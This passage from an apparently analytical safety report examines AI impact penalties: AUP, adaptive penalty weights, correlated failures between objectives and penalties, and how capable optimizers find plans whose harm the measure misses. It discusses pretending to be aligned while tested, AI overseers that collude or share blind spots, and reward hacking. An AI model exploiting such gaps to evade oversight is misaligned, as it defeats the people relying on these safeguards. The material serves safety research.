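If designers lower λ in steps that are too large, they can skip the range of values at which the robot does its task safely. Suppose the designers of the vase robot start at λ = 10 and subtract 5 each time. The robot stays idle at 10 and at 5, and at 0 it breaks the vase. If they halve λ instead, they reach 2.5 on the second step and the robot takes the detour. Halving can't skip a range whose upper end is more than twice its lower end, but designers don't know how wide the range is. Lindner and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that it can be very small and hard to find safely.

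Lowering the weight slowly also takes time, and competitors may not wait. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner lists three kinds of overhead that could tempt developers to cut corners: extra computation, the work of implementing the measure, and longer training if they start with a very cautious agent.

Turner worries more about a world in which people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. Impact penalties would probably be most useful in that world, because people could rely on low-impact agents while they looked for something better. But every developer would have to keep the penalty strong enough, and the first to lower it too far or remove it would cause a catastrophe for everyone.

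Small risks add up quickly across developers. If 20 developers each have a 2% chance per year of setting the weight too low, the chance that at least one does so is 33% in the first year and 87% within five years. One developer's caution protects people only from that developer's agent.

Paul Christiano, whose objection Turner quotes, doubts that this is the most likely way for things to go wrong. He expects AI to make the world change faster and faster until people no longer understand it, and expects them to keep going because they don't trust others to slow down. Low impact would help most if everyone had already agreed not to transform the world quickly and only feared doing it by accident. Christiano thinks such an agreement is unlikely. In both scenarios, competition limits what a penalty can achieve, and people will be more tempted to drop the penalty if it makes the AI much less useful.

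### What the penalty cost in early tests

In the AUP gridworlds, a good penalty weight interfered very little with the agent's task. Agents scored 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect. An agent without a penalty scored −1 in both Options and Damage, while the AUP agent that could plan ahead scored 1 in both.

The version of AUP that learned by trial and error had a harder trade-off between usefulness and allowing shutdown. It left its off-switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1, but at those weights it would never reach a goal in the other gridworlds.

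These gridworlds have only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions. SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent moves around the grid, creates and destroys cells, and earns reward for tasks such as filling marked areas with gray cells or removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the green cells, which represent what the designers care about but left out of the objective.

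The side effect score measures how far the green cells end up from the arrangement they would have had without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4.

The experimenters used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal. In most of the tasks, it trained with the penalty for another 3.9 million steps. The table compares the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

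| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Add gray cells, few green cells | higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Add gray cells, more green cells | lower | 63% of PPO's |
| Add gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% of PPO's |

On the second task, the AUP agent was also slower, with an average episode of about 780 steps compared with 472 for PPO.

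It is surprising that a penalty can increase reward, since it can't help an agent that already earns as much as possible. Turner and colleagues suspect that it helped the agent learn faster. On the first task, another algorithm without a penalty eventually earned more than AUP. So the gains may reflect how these agents learned more than how caution affects reward, and a more capable agent might not show them.

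The results also varied with the levels the experimenters happened to generate. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward but still had just over half of PPO's side effects. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, although extra goals had helped in the small gridworlds.

The choice of impact measure matters too. A cruder penalty, based on how many cells differed from their starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP on the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

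In SafeLife, the experimenters raised the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, which is the opposite of the usual proposal. When the weight started high, the agent didn't have time to learn a better way of doing the task, so it avoided the penalty by doing nothing. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. Starting low makes sense in a simulation, but an agent that learned this way in the real world could do a lot of damage before the penalty was strong enough to restrain it.

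The penalty also increased GPU time to 8 hours per run, compared with 6 for PPO. That is a modest increase in exchange for fewer side effects, but the developer who provides the extra computation may not be the one who benefits. According to the paper, where AUP lowers performance, developers may have an incentive to "cut corners" on safety to gain a competitive advantage.

### Letting failures set the weight

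Overman and Bayati avoid having to choose λ in advance. Designers choose an acceptable failure rate instead, and the weight rises or falls as failures occur. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent lists some possible actions and gives each a utility U. The list always includes a cautious fallback action.
2. Each overseer gives every action a score. An overseer can be a smaller model, a simple rule or anything else that produces a number.
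3. The penalty Δ for an action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's scores, ignoring signs.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λ × Δ, or the fallback if there is a tie.
5. Someone observes the loss ℓ, a number from 0 for no failure to 1 for a complete failure.

The weight for the next step is then

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

where α (alpha) is the target failure rate and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a failure raises λ by 0.09 and a safe step lowers it by 0.01.

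Suppose an agent faces the same three options at every step.

| Action | Utility U | Penalty Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 3 | 0 | safe |
| Careful | 7 | 1 | safe |
| Risky | 9 | 8 | failure |

The agent prefers the risky action while λ is below 2/7, or about 0.286. If λ starts at 0, the agent fails four times in a row. This raises λ to 0.36, so the agent switches to the careful action. After eight safe steps, λ falls to 0.28 and the agent takes the risky action again. From then on, it fails once every ten steps, which is the target rate.

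### The bound on failures

Adding up all the adjustments over T steps shows how the average loss depends on the weight:

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × T)

The average can stay far above the target only if λ keeps rising. But there is a weight λ̄ at which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, so the agent always chooses the fallback. If the fallback never fails, λ can only fall from there, and it never exceeds λ̄ + η. Therefore, if λ doesn't start above that level,

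average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − starting λ) / η + 1] / T

The last term shrinks as T grows. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

In the example, the careful action gains 4 over the fallback and has a penalty of 1, so the agent takes the fallback every time only when λ is at least 4. The bound is then 10% + 41/T, which is 51% after 100 steps and about 10.4% after 10,000.

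The bound is tighter if the overseers can reliably recognize harm. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ (kappa), and no action gains more than B over the fallback, then a weight of λ = B/κ is enough to prevent failures. Here that is 6/8 = 0.75, which reduces the extra term to 8.5/T. But if the overseers' scores contain errors that add up to at most σ (sigma), the agent may need a weight of B/(κ − 2σ). With σ = 2, the weight doubles to 1.5, and with σ = 4 this guarantee no longer holds.

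The bound also depends on how quickly and accurately failures are reported. If reports arrive up to D steps late, the extra term grows by only D/T. Random errors in the reports average out over time, but a consistent bias doesn't. If the reports understate every loss by 0.05, the true average can stay 0.05 above the target.

The most important assumption is that the fallback is safe. In the failing power grid, doing nothing causes a blackout. If the designers counted that as a failure, each blackout would raise λ and make the agent more likely to do nothing again, causing another blackout. The experimenters found that the scheme still met its targets with several fallbacks, but this helps only if at least one safe option is available.

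### What the adjustable penalty cost

Overman and Bayati tested the scheme on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with categories for ethical violations such as deception and stealing. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overseers were five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked for harm, dishonesty, unfairness, and violations of autonomy or trust. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the fallback was the available action with the fewest violations. Only violations beyond that minimum counted as failures.

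The experimenters ran each setting ten times for 100 steps in two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero* | Reward, *Hero* | Violations, *Pendragon* | Reward, *Pendragon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
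| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the loosest target reduced violations by about two-fifths without measurably lowering the reward. Its reward of 55.5 was not meaningfully higher than the baseline of 54.0, because rewards varied by about 7 points between runs. The strictest target lowered the reward by about 27%. In *Pendragon Rising*, even the loosest target lowered it by about 21%, so a designer who had seen only the first game would have badly underestimated how much reward the penalty could take away.

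Violations slightly exceeded the strictest target in both games, probably because λ started at 0 and 100 steps were too few for the extra term to disappear. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so the results also depend on that model's judgment. In a separate coding experiment, weaker overseers again kept a stronger agent's failure rate close to the target, but the agent solved fewer tasks.

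Another gridworld test shows why an adjustable weight can be better than a fixed one. The agent had to reach a goal without harming animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. In winter, it waited for up to 33 steps in a row with a fixed weight, despite having little to harm, and at most 12 with an adjustable one. The adjustable weight did lead to more harm that season. Over whole runs with nearly the same share of harmful steps, about 22.5%, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one.

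### Average failures and rare disasters

A limit on the average failure rate works well for mistakes that people can tolerate repeatedly. It does little to prevent rare catastrophes. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their scheme is less suited to such cases, and they recommend also monitoring individual actions for extreme risks.

In the example with three actions, any fixed weight between 0.286 and 4 would have made the agent choose the careful action every time, but the adjustable weight kept falling after safe steps until the agent failed again. One failure in ten might be acceptable if the risky action were telling a lie in a game, but not if it caused a regional blackout.

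A stricter target doesn't solve this. Multiplying the bound by T shows that it allows α × T failures plus a fixed number, which is 8.5 in the example if the agent starts with no penalty. Even if λ starts at 0.75, the bound allows one extra failure, which is too many for some disasters. A strict target also makes λ fall very slowly. With α = 0.001 and η = 0.1, it takes 10,000 safe steps to lower λ by 1, so an agent that starts out too cautious may stay idle for a long time.

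The scheme also can't respond much more strongly to a disaster than to an ordinary mistake without nearly ignoring the mistake, because no loss can exceed 1. If a lie counts as 1, a blackout raises λ by the same amount as a lie. If the blackout counts as 1 and the lie as 0.0001, the agent can tell many lies before λ rises much.

Lowering the penalty after every safe step resembles the reasoning Feynman criticized at NASA, where officials took successful flights as evidence that they needed less of a margin. But Overman and Bayati's scheme allows for failures and corrects the penalty after each one. It therefore suits agents that make many small decisions and have a reliable fallback, but someone still has to set a separate limit for disasters.

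### Can a measure be objective, safe and useful?

A better impact measure would make λ easier to set, but there may be a limit to how good a measure can be. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a measure can't be independent of human values if it both prevents every catastrophe and still lets the AI do most of what people want from it.

An impact penalty should ideally need no information about human values, prevent the agent from causing any catastrophe, and still let the agent act. The first two are easy to achieve together. Suppose no plan can get a reward above 1, and the penalty is 2 for anything except doing nothing. This penalty achieves both, but the agent never does anything.

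Shah illustrated the conflict with the board game Go. Suppose people had cared enormously about staying better at Go than any machine. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would then have been a catastrophe, although it changed very little in the physical world. An impact measure that doesn't account for human values can't distinguish AlphaGo from a harmless program with equally small effects, so it must either allow both or forbid both.

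Turner replied that people's goals aren't really like that, and that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, whereas people who lose to a Go program can still switch it off. Turner also asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact. Turner's reply is a reasonable answer to the Go example, but it doesn't show that a measure strict enough to prevent every real catastrophe would leave the agent able to do much. Shah acknowledged that the argument was not a proof, but thought it strong enough that anyone proposing a measure should explain why it doesn't apply.

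On AXRP, Krakovna largely agreed with Shah and gave an example from Stuart Armstrong. An agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, the spill may matter a lot. The agent can't tell how much the spill matters without knowing something about what people want.

However, Krakovna doesn't think an impact measure has to be independent of values. Designers could include some human preferences in how the measure describes the world, or in how much weight it gives to each option the agent might lose. One objection is that if designers have to learn people's preferences anyway, they might as well put them directly into the objective. Krakovna was unsure about this but suggested that a separate term for low impact could make the whole reward easier to interpret.

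Shah's argument is strongest against a penalty that is supposed to be enough on its own to make any agent safe. A penalty used as a safety margin doesn't have to fully meet any of the three conditions. It can include a little information about values, prevent only some disasters, and make the agent somewhat less useful.

The power grid is an example of what such a compromise might look like. Counting the neighbors' homes in the impact measure was enough to create a safe range for λ, and it required only one judgment about what people value. But within that range the agent still cut off the hospital, which neither its objective nor its penalty included.

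## Does the penalty fail at the same moments as the objective?

The penalty often fails when the objective does, because both usually depend on the same designers, training and model of the world. But a penalty like AUP doesn't need to specify what people value, so it can still work when designers have left something important out of the objective. The penalty's value as a safety margin depends largely on how many of the objective's failures come from such omissions.

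### Layers with holes

Engineers who use defense in depth arrange several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes this as the primary way to prevent nuclear accidents and limit their consequences, and calls the independent effectiveness of each level a "necessary element". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Defense in depth*, also calls for independent layers, so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust.

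In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known image by comparing each layer of protection to a slice of Swiss cheese. The layers may be alarms and automatic shutdowns, trained people, or written procedures. All of them have holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident can happen when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

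Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that result from decisions by designers, builders and managers and can lie dormant for years. Either can open holes in several slices at once. At Chernobyl, for example, operators switched off one safety system after another.

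A misspecified objective is a latent condition, a flaw present before anyone switches the agent on. If the mistake behind it also weakened the penalty, both could fail at the same moment. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in the usual version of the model, the holes in different layers line up by chance. That version obscures the shared mistake, and it leaves out an optimizer that searches for gaps in both layers.

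### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose the objective and the penalty each fail in 10% of situations, and harm follows only if both fail. Write p for this failure rate and ρ (rho) for the correlation between the two failures. The correlation is 0 if one failure gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always happen together. Then

chance that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation | Both fail | Penalty fails when the objective has failed |
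|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters most for an impact penalty, because designers add the penalty on the assumption that the objective is wrong somewhere. At a correlation of 0.5, a penalty that works 90% of the time overall works only 45% of the time when the objective fails.

An independent penalty can therefore be safer than a more reliable one. If the objective fails 10% of the time, adding an independent penalty that fails 20% of the time leaves a 2% chance that both fail. A penalty that fails 5% of the time, but whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the objective's, leaves about a 3.8% chance.

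Two layers' failures can be correlated even if neither layer affects the other. Suppose a fifth of all situations are hard, and each layer fails in half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each layer then fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent within the hard situations, both layers fail in a quarter of those, which is 5% of all situations. Both would fail in only 1% if the failures were independent across all situations.

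### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people or teams each write a program from the same specification and a computer uses the majority output. The method should be extremely reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

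Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson had 27 programs, which they ran on a million random tests, comparing the results with those of another program they trusted.

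Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. They failed on the same test 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

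About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its results. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees between them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They didn't blame the specification for these faults.

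Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and said that N-version programming might still be useful, though less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers and found the same pattern. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. On a million random tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through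 three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed the failures that only one program in a group had, but not those that two or more shared.

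Voting also helps more when different models write the programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

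Designers who use AI models to measure impact risk relying on models that share blind spots. In Overman and Bayati's game experiments, the five overseers were copies of one model, from the same company as the agent, so they may have shared more blind spots than five different models would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models that resemble it.

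These experiments don't show how strongly the failures of an objective and an impact penalty are correlated, because the two are not attempts at the same task. Measuring that correlation would be hard for rare disasters. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence when software must almost never fail. If two independent layers each failed once in 10,000 uses, they would fail together once in 100 million. To be 95% confident that the joint failure rate was no higher than that, testers would need about 300 million uses without a joint failure.

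### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much current alignment techniques share the same weaknesses. They compare a single technique that has a 1% chance of failure with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, they are much safer than the single technique, because all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance that all ten fail together is still 10%, and the single technique is safer.

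They examined these seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another AI's judgments, based on principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model with feedback from a weaker supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
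- Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They rate each technique against seven failure modes.

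| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
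| AIs collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five failure modes, so using all three gives much less protection than it may seem. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because the only failure mode they share is dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

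They call their analysis highly exploratory and say their list of failure modes is incomplete. They also rate iterated amplification inconsistently, marking it in their table as not prone to deception or collusion but writing in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Two techniques with the same failure mode won't necessarily fail at the same time, so nobody can calculate a correlation from these ratings.

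### An impact penalty against the same list

The ratings below are an exercise done for this report. Dung and Mai did not rate impact penalties. The ratings apply to an AUP penalty in the training reward.

| Failure mode | AUP | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safety | Unclear | AUP lowered reward in some tests but not in others |
| Extreme or sudden capability | Prone | A weight that restrains a weak agent may not restrain a stronger one |
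| Early pretense of alignment | Prone | A model with other goals could act cautiously only while people are testing it |
| Collusion | Not prone | The method doesn't use a second AI |
| Narrow bad training | Prone | Later training could undo the caution the agent has learned |
| Difficulty of judging | Not prone | Nobody has to judge the quality of the agent's work |
| Dangerous generalization | Prone | The agent may be cautious only in situations like those it trained in |

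On these ratings, AUP shares four of the five failure modes of RLHF, all except the difficulty of judging work. By this count, adding a penalty to a model that learned its objective from human feedback would be rather poor defense in depth.

The ratings depend on how designers apply the penalty. Overman and Bayati apply theirs when the agent chooses an action, so training the agent badly wouldn't remove it. But their overseers can be AI models, which makes collusion possible.

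The list also omits objectives that leave out something people care about, which is the main problem impact penalties are meant to address. RLHF can fail this way if the people giving feedback never think about the missing item. A penalty may still work in that case, so the exercise probably makes AUP look more redundant than it is.

### What can break both layers

The most serious cause of joint failure is a faulty model of the world. An agent uses the model's predictions both to decide which plan earns the most reward and to calculate each plan's impact, so if the predictions are wrong, both results can be wrong.

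Suppose the robot in the room with the vase wrongly predicts that the vase will survive a collision. The scaled penalty for walking into it falls from 0.60 to about 0.04, which comes only from moving away from the window. The total penalty for the direct route is now lower than for the detour, so no penalty weight will make the robot go around. Adding a large negative reward for breaking the vase to the objective wouldn't help either, because the robot would not expect to receive it.

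The designers' blind spots can also affect both layers. The same people often write the objective, choose the baseline and decide what the agent's sensors record. In the power grid example, they forgot the hospital in both the objective and the impact measure. A separate team could design the penalty, but the results from Virginia and Irvine suggest that people who never meet can still overlook the same things.

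Gaps in the training data can have a similar effect. An agent that has never encountered a certain kind of object may not have learned how such objects affect either its reward or the auxiliary goals. In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues found that side effects tended to increase with the number of levels they trained the agent on. They suspected that the network supplying the auxiliary goal could not represent so many levels properly, which would make the penalty less meaningful. The AUP agent still caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty.

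Training can also fail by producing an agent that ignores the penalty along with the rest of the reward, as Hubinger warned. Turner and colleagues point out that AUP restrains only the behavior the agent has learned, so an agent can still make damaging mistakes while it is learning.

Finally, an error in the objective can defeat the penalty directly, because the agent weighs reward against penalty. Suppose the designers of the vase robot mistakenly set the reward for crossing the room at 3 instead of 1. The direct route then scores 2.7 − 0.46 = 2.24 and the detour scores 2.187 − 0.107 = 2.08, so the robot breaks the vase. The impact measure is as accurate as before, but the extra reward for taking the direct route now outweighs the extra penalty.

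### What the penalty does not need to know

AUP is partly independent of the objective because it can work with random auxiliary goals, as Turner and colleagues showed in the original gridworlds. The designers' beliefs about what people value don't influence these goals, so a mistake in those beliefs can't carry over into them. In the later gridworld tests, AUP did well on the intended objective without being given it, and lost little on its inverse.

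The random goals still depend on how the agent perceives the world. If the robot's camera can't distinguish a whole vase from a cracked one, every random goal will give the two the same reward. Random goals can therefore compensate for something the designers forgot to value only if the agent can detect it.

The random goals used in the penalty also have to be ones the agent can learn to pursue. In one version of the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues skipped training the network and used a random formula to turn each image into a reward. This version did no better than an agent without a penalty on the task of removing red cells, but it prevented 48% of the side effects on the task where yellow cells appear at random. Choosing goals at random keeps the designers' opinions out of the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee a useful measure of impact.

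A rough calculation shows how much this partial independence might help. Suppose an agent without a penalty would do harm in 10% of situations, with 6 percentage points due to values missing from the objective and 4 due to errors in its world model. A penalty that prevents 90% of the harm from missing values but none of the harm from world-model errors would reduce the total to 0.6 + 4 = 4.6%.

| Change | Situations with harm |
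|---|---|
| No penalty | 10% |
| Penalty that misses a tenth of the omissions | 4.6% |
| Penalty that misses a hundredth of the omissions | 4.1% |
| First penalty, with half as many world-model errors | 2.6% |

The penalty prevents more than half of the harm, although it does nothing about one of the two causes. Making it ten times as good at what it already does well would hardly help. Designers would gain much more from improving the agent's predictions or adding a safeguard that doesn't use them, such as a spending limit that a bank enforces.

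### Ranking separate aims

Designers can also remove some of the links between the layers. An ordinary penalty is combined with the task reward into a single number. Nayebi proves that no single reward can make an agent fully open to correction in every environment where some catastrophes earn proxy reward and the agent can replace all its future rewards with a large constant. An agent that did so would also escape all its future penalties, because they are part of the same number.

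Nayebi's alternative is the agent with five separate aims, of which low impact ranks fourth, above only the task. Suppose the task reward is always between −1 and 1, and the designers want to rule out any impact of 0.5 or more. Weights of 10 for deference, 7 for the off-switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 1 for the task are then far enough apart to meet Nayebi's conditions. The task reward can change the total by at most 2, while an impact of 0.5 lowers it by 2.5. As long as the task reward stays within its limits, a mistake in it can't outweigh this penalty the way it did when the robot's reward for crossing was 3.

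The design doesn't protect against wrong beliefs, because the agent uses its own beliefs to assess both the aim for the off-switch and the aim for low impact. An action's impact is the average size of the change in the agent's expected score on each auxiliary goal. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one of which is for the off-switch to work. An action that lowers the chance of a working switch from 1 to 0.4, and leaves the other goal unchanged, has an impact of 0.3. With the weights above, the agent loses 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 on the aim for the switch and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 on the aim for low impact. But if the agent wrongly believes that the switch will keep working, it expects to lose nothing on either aim.

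Nayebi's bound on the chance of a safety failure holds even if errors in the five aims are correlated. It uses a single figure for the error in the agent's learned total across all five aims, and it adds the probabilities of the ways the agent could fail instead of multiplying them. This also makes the bound quite loose. With the weights above and errors of 0.01 in both the learned total and planning, the bound for a single step is 16%.

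For agents based on language models, Nayebi suggests a different signal for each aim. For example, designers could check truthfulness against retrieved documents and measure impact by how much an action changes the model's internal representation of the situation. An error in the documents needn't affect the impact measure, so these two aims would be less likely to fail together. But the signal for deference would be the probability the model assigns to stopping, which comes from the same network as the impact measure.

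## Does a partial measure give false assurance against a capable optimizer?

A partial measure can give false assurance. A penalty that works well on a weak agent may fail on a strong one, and developers who trust it may deploy more agents, or use them for riskier work, than they otherwise would. Many agents can also together make a change that the penalty stops any one of them from making alone. Defenders of impact penalties accept much of this, but answer that developers can use a penalty without relying on it.

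### Harm the measure doesn't record

A penalty on measured impact limits harm only if no available plan does great harm with a measured impact near zero. If such a plan exists, a stronger agent is more likely to find it. Suppose an agent with a penalty weight of 1 could follow any of these plans.

| Plan | Proxy reward | Measured impact | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
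| Openly harmful | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Harmful, but mostly unmeasured | 9 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, the agent chooses the openly harmful plan. With the penalty, a weak agent that has thought of only the first two plans chooses the careful one, so the penalty prevents all the harm. A stronger agent also finds the last plan and chooses it. It does as much harm as an agent without a penalty, and people may take longer to notice.

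The penalty can therefore be worse than no penalty if people use the same measure to decide when to step in. They would have stopped the openly harmful plan, but the last plan looks even safer than the careful one. Developers can reduce this danger by monitoring the agent independently of the impact measure.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article that sets out the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of the problem, says that wherever a perfect impact measure would restrict the agent, an imperfect one gives it a reason to look for gaps. If designers rule out the agent's preferred plan, its next choice may be a similar plan that happens not to count as impact.

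### What tests on a weak agent show

Suppose the measure misses most of the impact of one plan in a million, and the agent will choose such a plan whenever it finds one.

| Plans the agent compares per run | Chance of finding such a plan in one run | Chance that 1,000 test runs reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | practically zero |

Developers who test the weakest of these agents will probably see no harm in 1,000 runs, but the strongest agent, with the same penalty, would do harm in most runs. Tests are much more informative when the test agent searches as hard as the one developers will deploy.

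Developers can also calculate what an agent's clean record implies about agents that compare more plans. After 1,000 clean runs, they can be 95% confident that the agent fails in less than about 0.3% of runs. The same record is compatible with a failure rate of 26% for an agent that compares 100 times as many plans, and 95% for one that compares 1,000 times as many. To be confident that the agent comparing 100 times as many plans fails in less than 1% of runs, they would need about 30,000 clean runs with the original agent.

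Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the stronger agent only considers more plans of the same kinds. Arbital points out that a more intelligent agent also has new kinds of options, which no test of the weaker agent could have covered. Treating a clean test record as proof of a safety margin would repeat the mistake NASA officials made with the O-rings.

### When the agent's model of the world changes

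A stronger agent may also understand the world differently, which may stop the penalty from working even if the agent never looks for a gap in the measure. Suppose the measure counts how many things an action affects. In a weak agent's simple model, a careful plan affects 5 things out of 1,000 and a careless plan affects 400, so the penalty favors the careful plan.

As the agent learns more physics, it discovers that every action slightly affects everything. Both plans now count as affecting all 1,000 things, so they get the same penalty. Subtracting the same number from two scores doesn't change which is higher, so the agent chooses between the plans as if there were no penalty. If doing nothing still counts as zero impact, the agent may also become idle. Arbital warns that this change could come after the agent has become too intelligent for people to shut down.

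An agent that starts to consider very unlikely events can run into the opposite problem. According to Arbital, someone wrote a proposed penalty on a whiteboard as a fraction, and Yudkowsky was alarmed because the denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universe. A one-in-a-million chance of a penalty of 10 billion adds 10,000 to the expected penalty, far more than any ordinary reward. The agent would spend all its effort making that remote event even less likely. AUP also divides by a SCALE term, which its designers have to keep well above zero.

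AUP is less vulnerable to the problem that every action affects everything, because moving every air molecule slightly hardly changes what an agent can achieve. But Turner, its main author, thinks there is a decent chance that the idea has no simple, airtight implementation.

Arbital also gives a reason why a low-impact rule might hold up better than the alternatives as agents improve. A list of forbidden effects doesn't cover effects that become possible later, whereas a general rule to disturb less would. The hope is that low impact has a simple core that an agent can learn from a manageable amount of training, though Arbital acknowledges that nobody has yet stated that core precisely.

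### How far a model moves, and in which direction

Recent work on language models has tested other kinds of penalty against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in its objective. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers train a model on rewards from an automatic checker, such as tests for code. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, training rewards them as much as right ones.

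Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a common penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which here measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model. Write β (beta) for the penalty weight and p for the share of answers the checker accepts at the start. In an idealized model of training that begins at the reference model,

K ≤ (1 − p) / β

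change in the share of accepted wrong answers ≤ √(K / 2)

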